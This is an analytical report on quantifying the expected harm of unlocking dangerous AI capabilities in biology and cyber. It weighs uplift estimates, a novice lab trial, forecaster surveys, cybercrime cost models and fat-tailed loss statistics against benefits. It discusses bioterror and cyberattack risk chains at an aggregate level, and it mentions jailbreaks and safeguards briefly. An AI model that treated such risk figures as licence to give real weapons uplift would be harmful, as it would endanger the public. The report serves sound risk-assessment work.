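A ban on a whole category of research gives a project's benefits no weight once officials have placed it in that category. Under the July 2026 policy, though, benefits can help keep a project out of the prohibited category. Under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh the project's possible contribution to vaccines and drugs against its possible harm. How much the benefits count will depend on guidance that agencies have not yet published. Drug-resistance experiments will be an early test, because they fit one of the seven outcomes and Gryphon considered them uniquely critical for approving new antivirals.

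A government can reasonably ban research without weighing its benefits if the risks are large enough. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest published figure, a year of work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus would have to produce more than $20 billion in benefits to be worthwhile, and a government could doubt that it would without examining each proposal. But if Fouchier is right, a ban would prevent useful research while avoiding almost no risk.

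A ban may also be better than review if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 99 of 100 projects are worth $1 million each and the other would do $1 billion of expected harm. A review that approves every good project and catches the bad one 90% of the time leaves $100 million of expected harm against $99 million of benefits, so banning all 100 is better by $1 million. If reviewers catch the bad project 95% of the time, the expected harm falls to $50 million and review is better by $49 million. The case for a ban therefore depends on how reliably reviewers catch the rare dangerous project, which nobody has measured.

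The penalties may also deter work that the ban allows. A laboratory that receives $2 million a year in federal funds could lose $10 million over five years of ineligibility. If it sees a 5% chance that officials will later decide a project broke the rules, the expected penalty is $500,000. It would then drop a project worth $400,000 to the laboratory, even if the project were worth $5 million to society. Some prohibited work may also continue without federal money, since the ban covers only federal funding and the government would need new legislation to stop privately funded research.

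The paused tuberculosis projects show how much the choice of category matters. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year. Suppose the roughly 20 projects together have a 1% chance of making a treatment that prevents a tenth of those deaths available a year earlier. Cancelling them would then cause 1,200 expected deaths. To prevent as many, the ban would have to remove a combined 0.06% chance of an outbreak that killed 2 million people. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate about that much risk from one laboratory working on a transmissible flu virus for one year. The risk from the tuberculosis projects is probably far lower, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

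## From added capability to expected harm

A laboratory accident happens to someone who was trying to avoid one. Misuse of an AI model starts with someone who wants to cause harm, so an estimate has to begin with how many people would try. The analyst then multiplies that number by a series of probabilities and by the damage a successful attack would do:

expected harm per year = N × p × (1 − c) × D

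The expected harm per year is N × p × (1 − c) × D, where N is the number of people who try to cause harm in a year, p is each person's chance of mastering the technical task, c is the chance that something stops them anyway (the police, a supplier's checks or their own mistakes), and D is the average damage if they succeed. Uplift is how much a model raises p compared with the other tools available. The added harm is how much unlocking the capability raises the whole product.

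Suppose 100 people a year would attempt an attack, each has a 0.1% chance of mastering the task, something stops 80% of those who do, and an attack costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model triples the chance of mastering the task to 0.3%, the expected harm rises to $600 million, so unlocking adds $400 million. If easier access also persuades another 50 people to try, the expected harm rises to $900 million, so unlocking adds $700 million.

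In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated such a chain for an individual or very small group trying to start an epidemic with a known virus. The column for AI help assumes that models enable an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also help with planning, and that nobody adds new safeguards. Brackets show 90% ranges.

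| Quantity | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths if an epidemic starts | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | The same |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

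The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates. In their median estimates, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year.

The number of people who would try is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate of recorded incidents.

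### How errors compound

If an analyst estimates each of five factors at twice its true value, their product is 32 times too high. Unrelated errors partly cancel, but if each of the five is uncertain by a factor of three, the product is still uncertain by a factor of about 12.

Righetti's estimates are also too low for a welfare calculation because the ranges are skewed. The table lists 2,000 deaths a year, although 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. The 2,000 is the median of 100,000 simulations, but a welfare estimate needs the mean, which is higher because a few simulations end in enormous death tolls. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a common skewed shape) with roughly the ranges in the table, the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it. AI help would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

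The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose 1,000 people try. Ten are trained, half of them can do the task, and 80% of those avoid being stopped. Of the 990 untrained people, one in 1,000 can do the task, and 10% of those avoid being stopped. Together, the two groups average 4.1 successful attacks. An analyst who multiplied the overall averages (a 0.6% chance of being able to do the task and a 10.7% chance of not being stopped) would expect only 0.64, because the people who can do the task are also harder to stop.

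Intent and ability are linked too. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that people with more training were more likely to consider such an attack, and someone who expects to succeed has more reason to try. Righetti therefore assumed that AI help would double the rate of attempts among science graduates. A model of uplift alone would leave out this increase in attempts.

### A laboratory trial with novices

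The best public evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual biology classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

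Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

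So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result still rules out some large effects. For the core tasks, the 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible but a fivefold increase does not. The same counts give a range for the difference in success rates, from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. A ten-point gain like the one in Righetti's scenario is therefore unlikely for these novices and models, but that scenario involves different people and a longer project.

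When an analyst applies the trial to other people, the estimate depends on whether they use the ratio or the difference. If someone's chance without AI is 0.1%, the highest plausible ratio raises it to 0.26%, while the highest plausible difference raises it to 7.1%, which is 27 times as high. The ratio seems more reasonable for people who start with almost no chance, but the trial did not test this.

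The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. These omissions make real success less likely than the trial's rates suggest, with or without AI. Trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions, did not take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial, but the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

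### What developers say about newer models

Participants in the trial mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences. Models have advanced a great deal since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's November models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Newer models may therefore make fewer of the analytical mistakes that held participants back, but they may be no better at teaching someone to handle cells.

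In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the underlying model as able to meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. In November, it reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

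These ratings are useful for deciding when to add safeguards, but they don't give an analyst a value for p. "Meaningful help" could mean raising someone's chance from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 11%, and the added expected harm would be 100 times as large in the second case. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would narrow the range more than another rating would.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

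Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median answers were:

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
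|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The last row combines three safeguards. Developers keep the weights of the most advanced models private, they protect those models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and major economies require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

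The figures of 1.25% and 0.4% rest on the same assumptions about what AI can do, and they differ by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, that is 850 expected deaths a year, or a loss of $8.5 billion at $10 million per life. The study's headline figures of 1.5% and 0.4% would give a difference of 1.1 points and 1,100 expected deaths a year, but those two figures rest on different assumptions about what AI can do.

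Both totals are minimums in one respect, because they are based on exactly 100,000 deaths per epidemic and the question was about epidemics that kill more. If the average toll were a million, the total of 850 would become 8,500. The totals also leave out smaller outbreaks, illness and economic damage.

The harm a developer would cause by unlocking a capability could be lower than these figures. DNA companies could still screen orders after a developer relaxed its own classifiers. If screening accounted for half of the 0.85 points, the developer's restrictions would account for at most 425 of the 850 deaths. Rival models would reduce that number further. The experts could also have overestimated the risk.

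In later tests, AI models met one of the study's two assumptions but not the other. By April 2025, o3 could match top virologists on the written test, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. But in the laboratory trial that summer, only about 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, which were easier than making influenza virus from start to finish. The figure of 850 deaths therefore depends on an ability that mid-2025 models did not give novices.

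Forecasters surveyed after o3 had passed the written test put the risk well below 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about the laboratory trial before its results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual rate. Respondents put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 killing at least 100,000 people or costing $1 trillion at 0.3%, and those who took a second survey after seeing the trial result lowered it to 0.2%.

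The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, people seem to expect a large rise in risk when they imagine a model passing a difficult test, and a smaller one once a model has passed it. Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their estimate, so an analyst should not assume that harm rises in proportion to uplift.

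### Cyber harm

Cyberattacks are common enough to count. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). If the number of breaches varied only by chance, it would typically differ from its average by about 150, so a 5% rise, or 1,100 breaches, would be easy to see. By contrast, if the yearly risk of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, decades could still pass without one.

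Breach counts do not show which breaches AI caused. The same framework found no public source with complete figures for AI-enabled attacks, even on large financial companies, which are among the most closely watched targets. Reported attacks have risen, but so has defenders' use of AI, and a change in who contributes to Verizon's data could also change the total.

The total cost of cybercrime is also uncertain. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides this into $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year. That is much smaller than the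 uncertainty about the starting figure, so an analyst could detect it only by measuring the same things in the same way each year.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps and estimated the probability of each step given that the previous one had worked, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

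Small gains at each step of an attack can greatly raise its overall chance of success. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. If AI raises every step to 60%, the attack succeeds 13% of the time, about twice as often. If AI raises only one step to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.5% of the time.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the numbers in a risk model of one kind of ransomware attack (ransomware criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it private), and nine did so. For the other eight attacks, they had an AI model play five different experts. Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine risk models with the AI available in late 2025, and no single factor drove the increase in all seven.

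On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and this gap is a good reason to follow that advice.

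*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how a developer releases the model. It starts from the $500 billion estimate, calculates how much harm public access to a highly capable model would add, and multiplies that by a factor for each kind of release. The factor is 1 for public access through a hosted service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. The paper's evidence of capability is AISI's 32-step test on a simulated corporate network. No model completed it before 2026, but GPT-5.5 has since completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

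By Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm, or 13% of the cost of cybercrime. The added harm scales with the estimated global cost of cybercrime, and the 90% range for that cost alone gives a range of $13 billion to $133 billion. Anterola and colleagues also chose the release factors and most other inputs themselves, for illustration. When they applied the same method to biology, they decided that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

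The $67 billion figure, even if correct, would not be the marginal effect of unlocking one model, because Anterola and colleagues compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have none, and Murray and colleagues also start from little or no AI use. If 39% of attackers still lacked a substitute after a year, as in Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers, unlocking would add about $26 billion a year in harm at that point, before counting the benefit to defenders.

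Cyberattacks can also cause rare disasters for which there are no useful counts. In a July 2026 report on attacks on the US power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. The number of ordinary breaches gives almost no information about the chance of such an attack, so an analyst has to estimate that chance step by step, as with an epidemic.

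## Counting harms when rare disasters dominate the total

The totals of 850 and 1,100 expected deaths a year are based on only 100,000 deaths per epidemic. They are far too low if a few epidemics kill hundreds of millions of people, because those few can make up most of the average toll.

### Power-law tails

A distribution has a power-law tail if, above some size, making a loss ten times as large always divides its probability by the same number. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *X* exceeds *x* is

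P(X > x) = (L / x)^α

where *L* is the smallest loss and α is the exponent. With an exponent of 2, losses above $10 billion are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 billion. With an exponent of 1 they are 10 times rarer, and with an exponent of 0.5 only about 3 times. A smaller exponent therefore means a fatter tail.

Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that death tolls from epidemics can have a fat tail even if growth rates have a thin one. This is possible because infections multiply. An outbreak that grows by 10% a day for 100 days ends up about 14,000 times as large, while one that grows by 15% a day ends up 1.2 million times as large.

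When the exponent is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the mean is infinite. Suppose every epidemic kills at least 100,000 people and the exponent is 1. Half of all epidemics then kill between 100,000 and 200,000 people, a quarter between 200,000 and 400,000, an eighth between 400,000 and 800,000, and so on. Each range is half as likely as the one before but twice as deadly, so each adds the same amount to the mean, about 69,000 deaths. Without an upper limit there are infinitely many ranges, so the sum is infinite. With an exponent below 1, each range adds more than the one before. With an exponent of 2, each range adds half as much as the one before (100,000, then 50,000, then 25,000), and the mean is 200,000.

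No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll is finite. The table assumes that an epidemic kills between 100,000 and 8 billion people. It also assumes that unlocking adds 1.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is the difference between the Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures. The exponents are illustrative because nobody has measured the tail for epidemics caused with the help of AI.

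| Exponent | Median toll | Mean toll | Added expected deaths per year | Share of those deaths from epidemics that kill over 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141,000 | 200,000 | 2,200 | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 12,400 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 397,000 | 28 million | 311,000 | 65% |

The median death tolls in the three cases differ by less than a factor of three, so someone who had seen only a few epidemics could hardly tell the cases apart. But the expected death tolls differ by a factor of 141. When the exponent is 0.5, fewer than 1 in 150 epidemics kill more than a billion people, yet those epidemics account for almost two-thirds of expected deaths.

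The average of past losses is usually too low when the tail is this fat. With an exponent of 0.5, only about 1 epidemic in 18 kills more than the mean of 28 million. If an analyst has records of ten epidemics, there is a 56% chance that all ten were below the mean, which puts their average below it too. Occasionally the records will include a giant epidemic, and the average will be far too high. The errors cancel out over many such samples, but the analyst has only one sample to work from.

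### Evidence from epidemics and cyberattacks

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median was 76,000 deaths and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted a power law to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, adjusted so that no epidemic could kill more than the world's population. The estimated exponent was about 0.62. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so an exponent above 1 remains possible. They estimate a true mean of 20.1 million deaths for these large epidemics, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

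Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the data and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean even without a cap, fits them at least as well as a power law. The power law matched the log-normal's fit only for the 21 largest epidemics. The estimated exponent also rose as Corral raised the minimum death toll, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

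Under either distribution, an analyst should adjust the recorded average of 4.9 million deaths per epidemic upwards, so this dispute matters less for a welfare estimate. Corral's fitted curve has a mean of about 25 million deaths, or about 11 million if no epidemic can kill more than 7.7 billion people. It is less clear how far to adjust the average for an epidemic caused with AI. Most of the record predates modern medicine, which would make it overstate the deaths, but it contains no pathogens that anyone designed to spread, which could make it understate them.

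Cyber losses also seem to have fat tails. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 (±0.1) for the number of people whose personal data a breach exposes. They calculated that with such a tail, total losses grow faster than time, so the yearly average keeps rising as the record gets longer. At 0.7, a record twice as long contains about 2.7 times the losses. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite later studies that put the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

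The estimates vary, though. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found results consistent with an infinite mean for some kinds of incident between 2008 and 2020, but the results varied widely. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a log-normal and a capped power law fit large hacks since 2014 equally well. A cap makes sense because a breach cannot expose more accounts than exist. If the tail is as fat as some estimates suggest, even an accurate count of last year's cybercrime damage could leave out much of the expected damage.

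### The dismal theorem

Economists have debated fat tails mostly in connection with climate change. The debate began with the dismal theorem in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under certain assumptions, the theorem implies that people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to protect themselves against a catastrophe, however unlikely. The proof combines a statistical fact with an assumption about how people value money.

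Not knowing how widely outcomes vary raises the probability an analyst should assign to extreme outcomes. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An analyst who used the average, 2, would put the chance of a result below −10 at about 3 in 10 million. The correct method, calculating the chance for each spread and averaging the results, gives about 2 in 10,000, some 750 times as much. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the spread is 3.

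Weitzman allows the spread to take any positive value, and people have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite number of them, because extreme events are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency from experience.

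The assumption about money is that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less. Economists often write the value of an extra dollar as

C^(−η)

where *C* is consumption as a share of today's level and η is called risk aversion. With η at 2, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth 4 times as much as today if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen by 99%. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit.

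To combine the two parts, Weitzman lets *y* be the natural logarithm of future consumption, so that *C* = e^y and today's level is *y* = 0. If *f*(*y*) is the probability density of each outcome, the average value of an extra dollar in the future is

∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

In the worst outcomes, the density *f*(*y*) falls as a power of *y*, while the value of an extra dollar, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially. Suppose the density falls with the tenth power and η is 2. Between *y* = −10 and *y* = −100, the density becomes 10^10 times smaller, but an extra dollar becomes about 10^78 times more valuable. The integral is therefore infinite, and so is the amount of present consumption people should be willing to give up for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption.

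Weitzman did not suggest that anyone should spend an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he assumed a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and tied it to a number that works like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. Call this number *V*. If *V* is 1,000, people would need 10% more consumption to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance that civilisation ends. With η at 2, the share of consumption they would pay to remove a chance *q* of that outcome is

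qV / (1 + qV)

In Weitzman's own example, *q* is 0.5% and *V* is 1,000, and they would pay 83% of their consumption. They would pay 33% if *V* were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000. Estimates of the value of a statistical life support a *V* of roughly 100 for one person's own death, but nobody knows how much larger it should be for the loss of civilisation.

### Nordhaus, Pindyck and Weitzman's answer

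Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), argues that if the value of an extra dollar had no limit, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. In practice, societies accept small risks of disaster when removing them would cost too much. The theorem also relies on outcomes that are hard to take literally, such as *y* = −10, where a person who now lives on $50,000 a year would have to live on $2.27.

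Nordhaus also measured past falls in economic output, using data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The declines had a power-law tail with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for the very worst. The average value of an extra dollar is finite if this exponent exceeds η, so with η at 2 the declines were not severe enough for the theorem to apply. However, the margin for the worst declines is small, and a record of national crises since 1950 contains no collapse of the world economy.

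Nordhaus also points out that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be, not how much a particular policy would improve it. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice between policies. Similarly, an analyst assessing whether to unlock a capability should count only the part of the tail that the restriction removes. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the restriction, the difference is undefined.

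In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepted that uncertainty could produce a fat tail but rejected the assumption that an extra dollar could have unlimited value. That value should become very large as people approach starvation, but not infinite. If it has any limit, willingness to pay is also finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify paying more than a fat-tailed one.

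In Pindyck's climate model, a fat-tailed distribution of warming can justify paying more or less for prevention than a thin-tailed one, depending on where the value of an extra dollar is capped. Both distributions give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. If an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable once consumption has fallen by 89%, it is worth on average 12.2 times as much as today with the thin tail and 11.0 times as much with the fat one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. If the cap applies only after a 94% fall, the figures are 13.0 and 17.0, so the fat tail justifies paying more.

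That reversal supports Weitzman's answer to both critics. He had already conceded in the original paper that adding a limit removes the infinity, but the result then depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he added that Nordhaus's objection to the formula for the value of money showed how fragile the results of Nordhaus's own climate model were, because it used the same formula. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman emphasized the exact mathematics less than the general point that how an analysis of a possible catastrophe treats the worst outcomes should noticeably affect its results.

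Later work has shown when the limit matters. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) describes a climate study by Newbold and Daigneault in which people should pay 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption can never fall below about 0.5% of today's level, but 99% if it can fall to a ten-millionth. In other studies, people should initially cut emissions more than they would if they knew how strongly the climate will respond, but they learn enough over time to change course. A developer can also change course with a hosted model, but not after publishing the model's weights.

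Together, the replies refute the claim that willingness to pay is unlimited, but not the warning about sensitivity. Weitzman listed biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the other risks the theorem might apply to, though he considered climate change more worrying. He was fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, partly because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes and the altered plants would probably compete poorly in the wild. That argument is less reassuring for a pathogen designed to spread.

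### What analysts can do instead

Suppose unlocking a capability would bring $100 billion a year in benefits and add the 1.1 points of epidemic risk from the earlier table. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $22 billion a year with an exponent of 2, $124 billion with an exponent of 1, and $3.1 trillion with an exponent of 0.5. An analyst who doesn't know the exponent has several options, all with drawbacks.

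**Capping the loss.** The figures above cap deaths at 8 billion. Lowering the cap to 800 million, perhaps because remote communities would survive, leaves the harm at $22 billion for an exponent of 2 but cuts it from $3.1 trillion to about $1 trillion for an exponent of 0.5. The cap therefore matters most at the lower exponent, where the analyst knows least. The table rules out tolls above 8 billion and rescales the other probabilities. If the analyst instead treats every larger toll as exactly 8 billion, expected deaths with an exponent of 0.5 double to about 621,000 a year.

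An analyst can estimate the risk of human extinction separately and give survival its own value, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on that value. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, an added extinction risk of 1 in 10 million a year costs $8 billion a year. Including 100 future people for every person alive today raises the cost to about $800 billion. Nobody can derive from market data how many future people to count. The $10 million figure is also doubtful here, because it comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves. Multiplied by 8 billion, it gives $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year.

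An analyst can report the values at which unlocking breaks even. Benefits of $100 billion equal the value of 10,000 lives. If unlocking adds 1.1 percentage points of risk, it breaks even when the average epidemic kills about 909,000 people, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.05. With an exponent of 0.5 instead, unlocking is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.035 percentage points of risk. Decision-makers can use these figures to see what they need to find out, but the evidence may be too weak to settle the decision. For example, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of 0.62 is below 1.05, but the top of its range is well above 1.05.

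A government could limit the probability of ruin by forbidding any unlocking that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills over a billion people. In the example, unlocking adds about 1 in a million if the exponent is 1, which is within the limit, and about 7 in 100,000 if the exponent is 0.5, which exceeds it. This rule avoids assigning a value to civilisation, but it still requires an estimate of the tail, and it ignores the benefits of unlocking and any epidemic below the threshold, such as one that kills 900 million. The limit also applies to each unlocking separately, so 100 unlockings that each added the full 1 in 100,000 would together add about 1 in 1,000 a year.

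Under **minimax regret**, a choice's regret is how much less it yields than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The analyst lists the possible circumstances, finds each choice's largest possible regret, and picks the choice with the smallest one.

| Exponent | Net gain from unlocking, per year | Regret after unlocking | Regret after keeping the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $78 billion | 0 | $78 billion |
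| 1 | −$24 billion | $24 billion | 0 |
| 0.5 | −$3.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion | 0 |

The largest regret is $3.0 trillion for unlocking and $78 billion for keeping the restriction, so this rule favours the restriction. The method's main attraction is that the analyst doesn't need to know how likely each exponent is. But the answer depends on which cases the analyst includes. Without the bottom row, the largest regret is $24 billion for unlocking and $78 billion for keeping the restriction, so the rule favours unlocking. It would also favour unlocking if the analyst added a case in which the capability leads to $5 trillion a year in medical benefits and does little harm.

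Break-even values are probably the most useful of these for a developer or regulator, because they show the disagreement that a cap or a list of cases would hide. It also makes sense to limit the probability of ruin if the worst outcome would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

### Whether fat-tailed gains cancel fat-tailed harms

Estimates should count rare, very large benefits as well as rare disasters, because an analyst who gives only the harms a fat tail will favour restriction almost automatically. Unlocking a capability might cause a disaster that costs trillions, but restricting it might prevent a discovery worth as much. A small fraction of innovations earns most of the returns, and Chen and Wang cite a study by Silverberg and Verspagen that found exponents below 1 for the financial returns from some technological innovations.

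The objection is much weaker for gains in consumption, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. With risk aversion of 2, the formula for the value of an extra dollar implies that total well-being is −1/*C*, plus a constant. If consumption starts at 1, doubling it raises well-being from −1 to −0.5, a gain of 0.5, and even unlimited consumption would raise it only to zero, a gain of 1. Halving consumption lowers well-being by 1, and a 90% fall lowers it by 9. A 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption is therefore as bad as a 9% chance of unlimited consumption is good. Weitzman's 2011 article relies on the same asymmetry, in which welfare has an upper limit but practically no lower one.

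This reply has limits. With risk aversion of 1, doubling consumption exactly offsets halving it, and the welfare gains from higher consumption have no upper limit. Diminishing value also makes a big difference only when gains would transform people's incomes, so it matters little when a large total gain is small per person. An innovation worth $1 trillion a year, shared equally among 8 billion people, gives each of them $125, and for most of them the last of those dollars is worth nearly as much as the first.

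The reply does not work for lives saved, because at $10 million per life the millionth life saved is worth as much as the first. Suppose epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people have a 2% chance of occurring naturally each year, and their death tolls follow the same distribution as those of epidemics caused with AI. If unlocking adds 1.1 percentage points to the annual risk of such an epidemic but also leads to vaccines and treatments that prevent 55% of deaths from natural ones, expected deaths stay the same. This holds for an exponent of 2, 1 or 0.5, because the mean toll is a factor in both the deaths added and the deaths prevented, so it cancels out. The analyst can therefore compare 1.1 points with 55% of 2% without estimating the tail.

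The benefits and harms cancel only for innovations that protect people against the same kind of disaster that misuse could cause. A cancer drug can't save more people in a year than cancer would have killed, and about 60 million people die of all causes in an ordinary year. A pandemic could in principle kill many times that number. A capability that helps mainly with ordinary diseases therefore has a limited benefit to weigh against a fat-tailed harm, while one that speeds up vaccines for new pathogens may reduce the same risk of extreme death tolls that its misuse would increase.

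## Models that weigh faster innovation against catastrophe

Most dangerous AI capabilities would speed up many kinds of research, not just work on preventing the disaster their misuse could cause. They might also make one kind of catastrophe more likely. Economists have built models that combine both effects in a single total. They disagree more about how dangerous the technology is and how much the distant future is worth than about the mathematics.

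### What a year of science is worth

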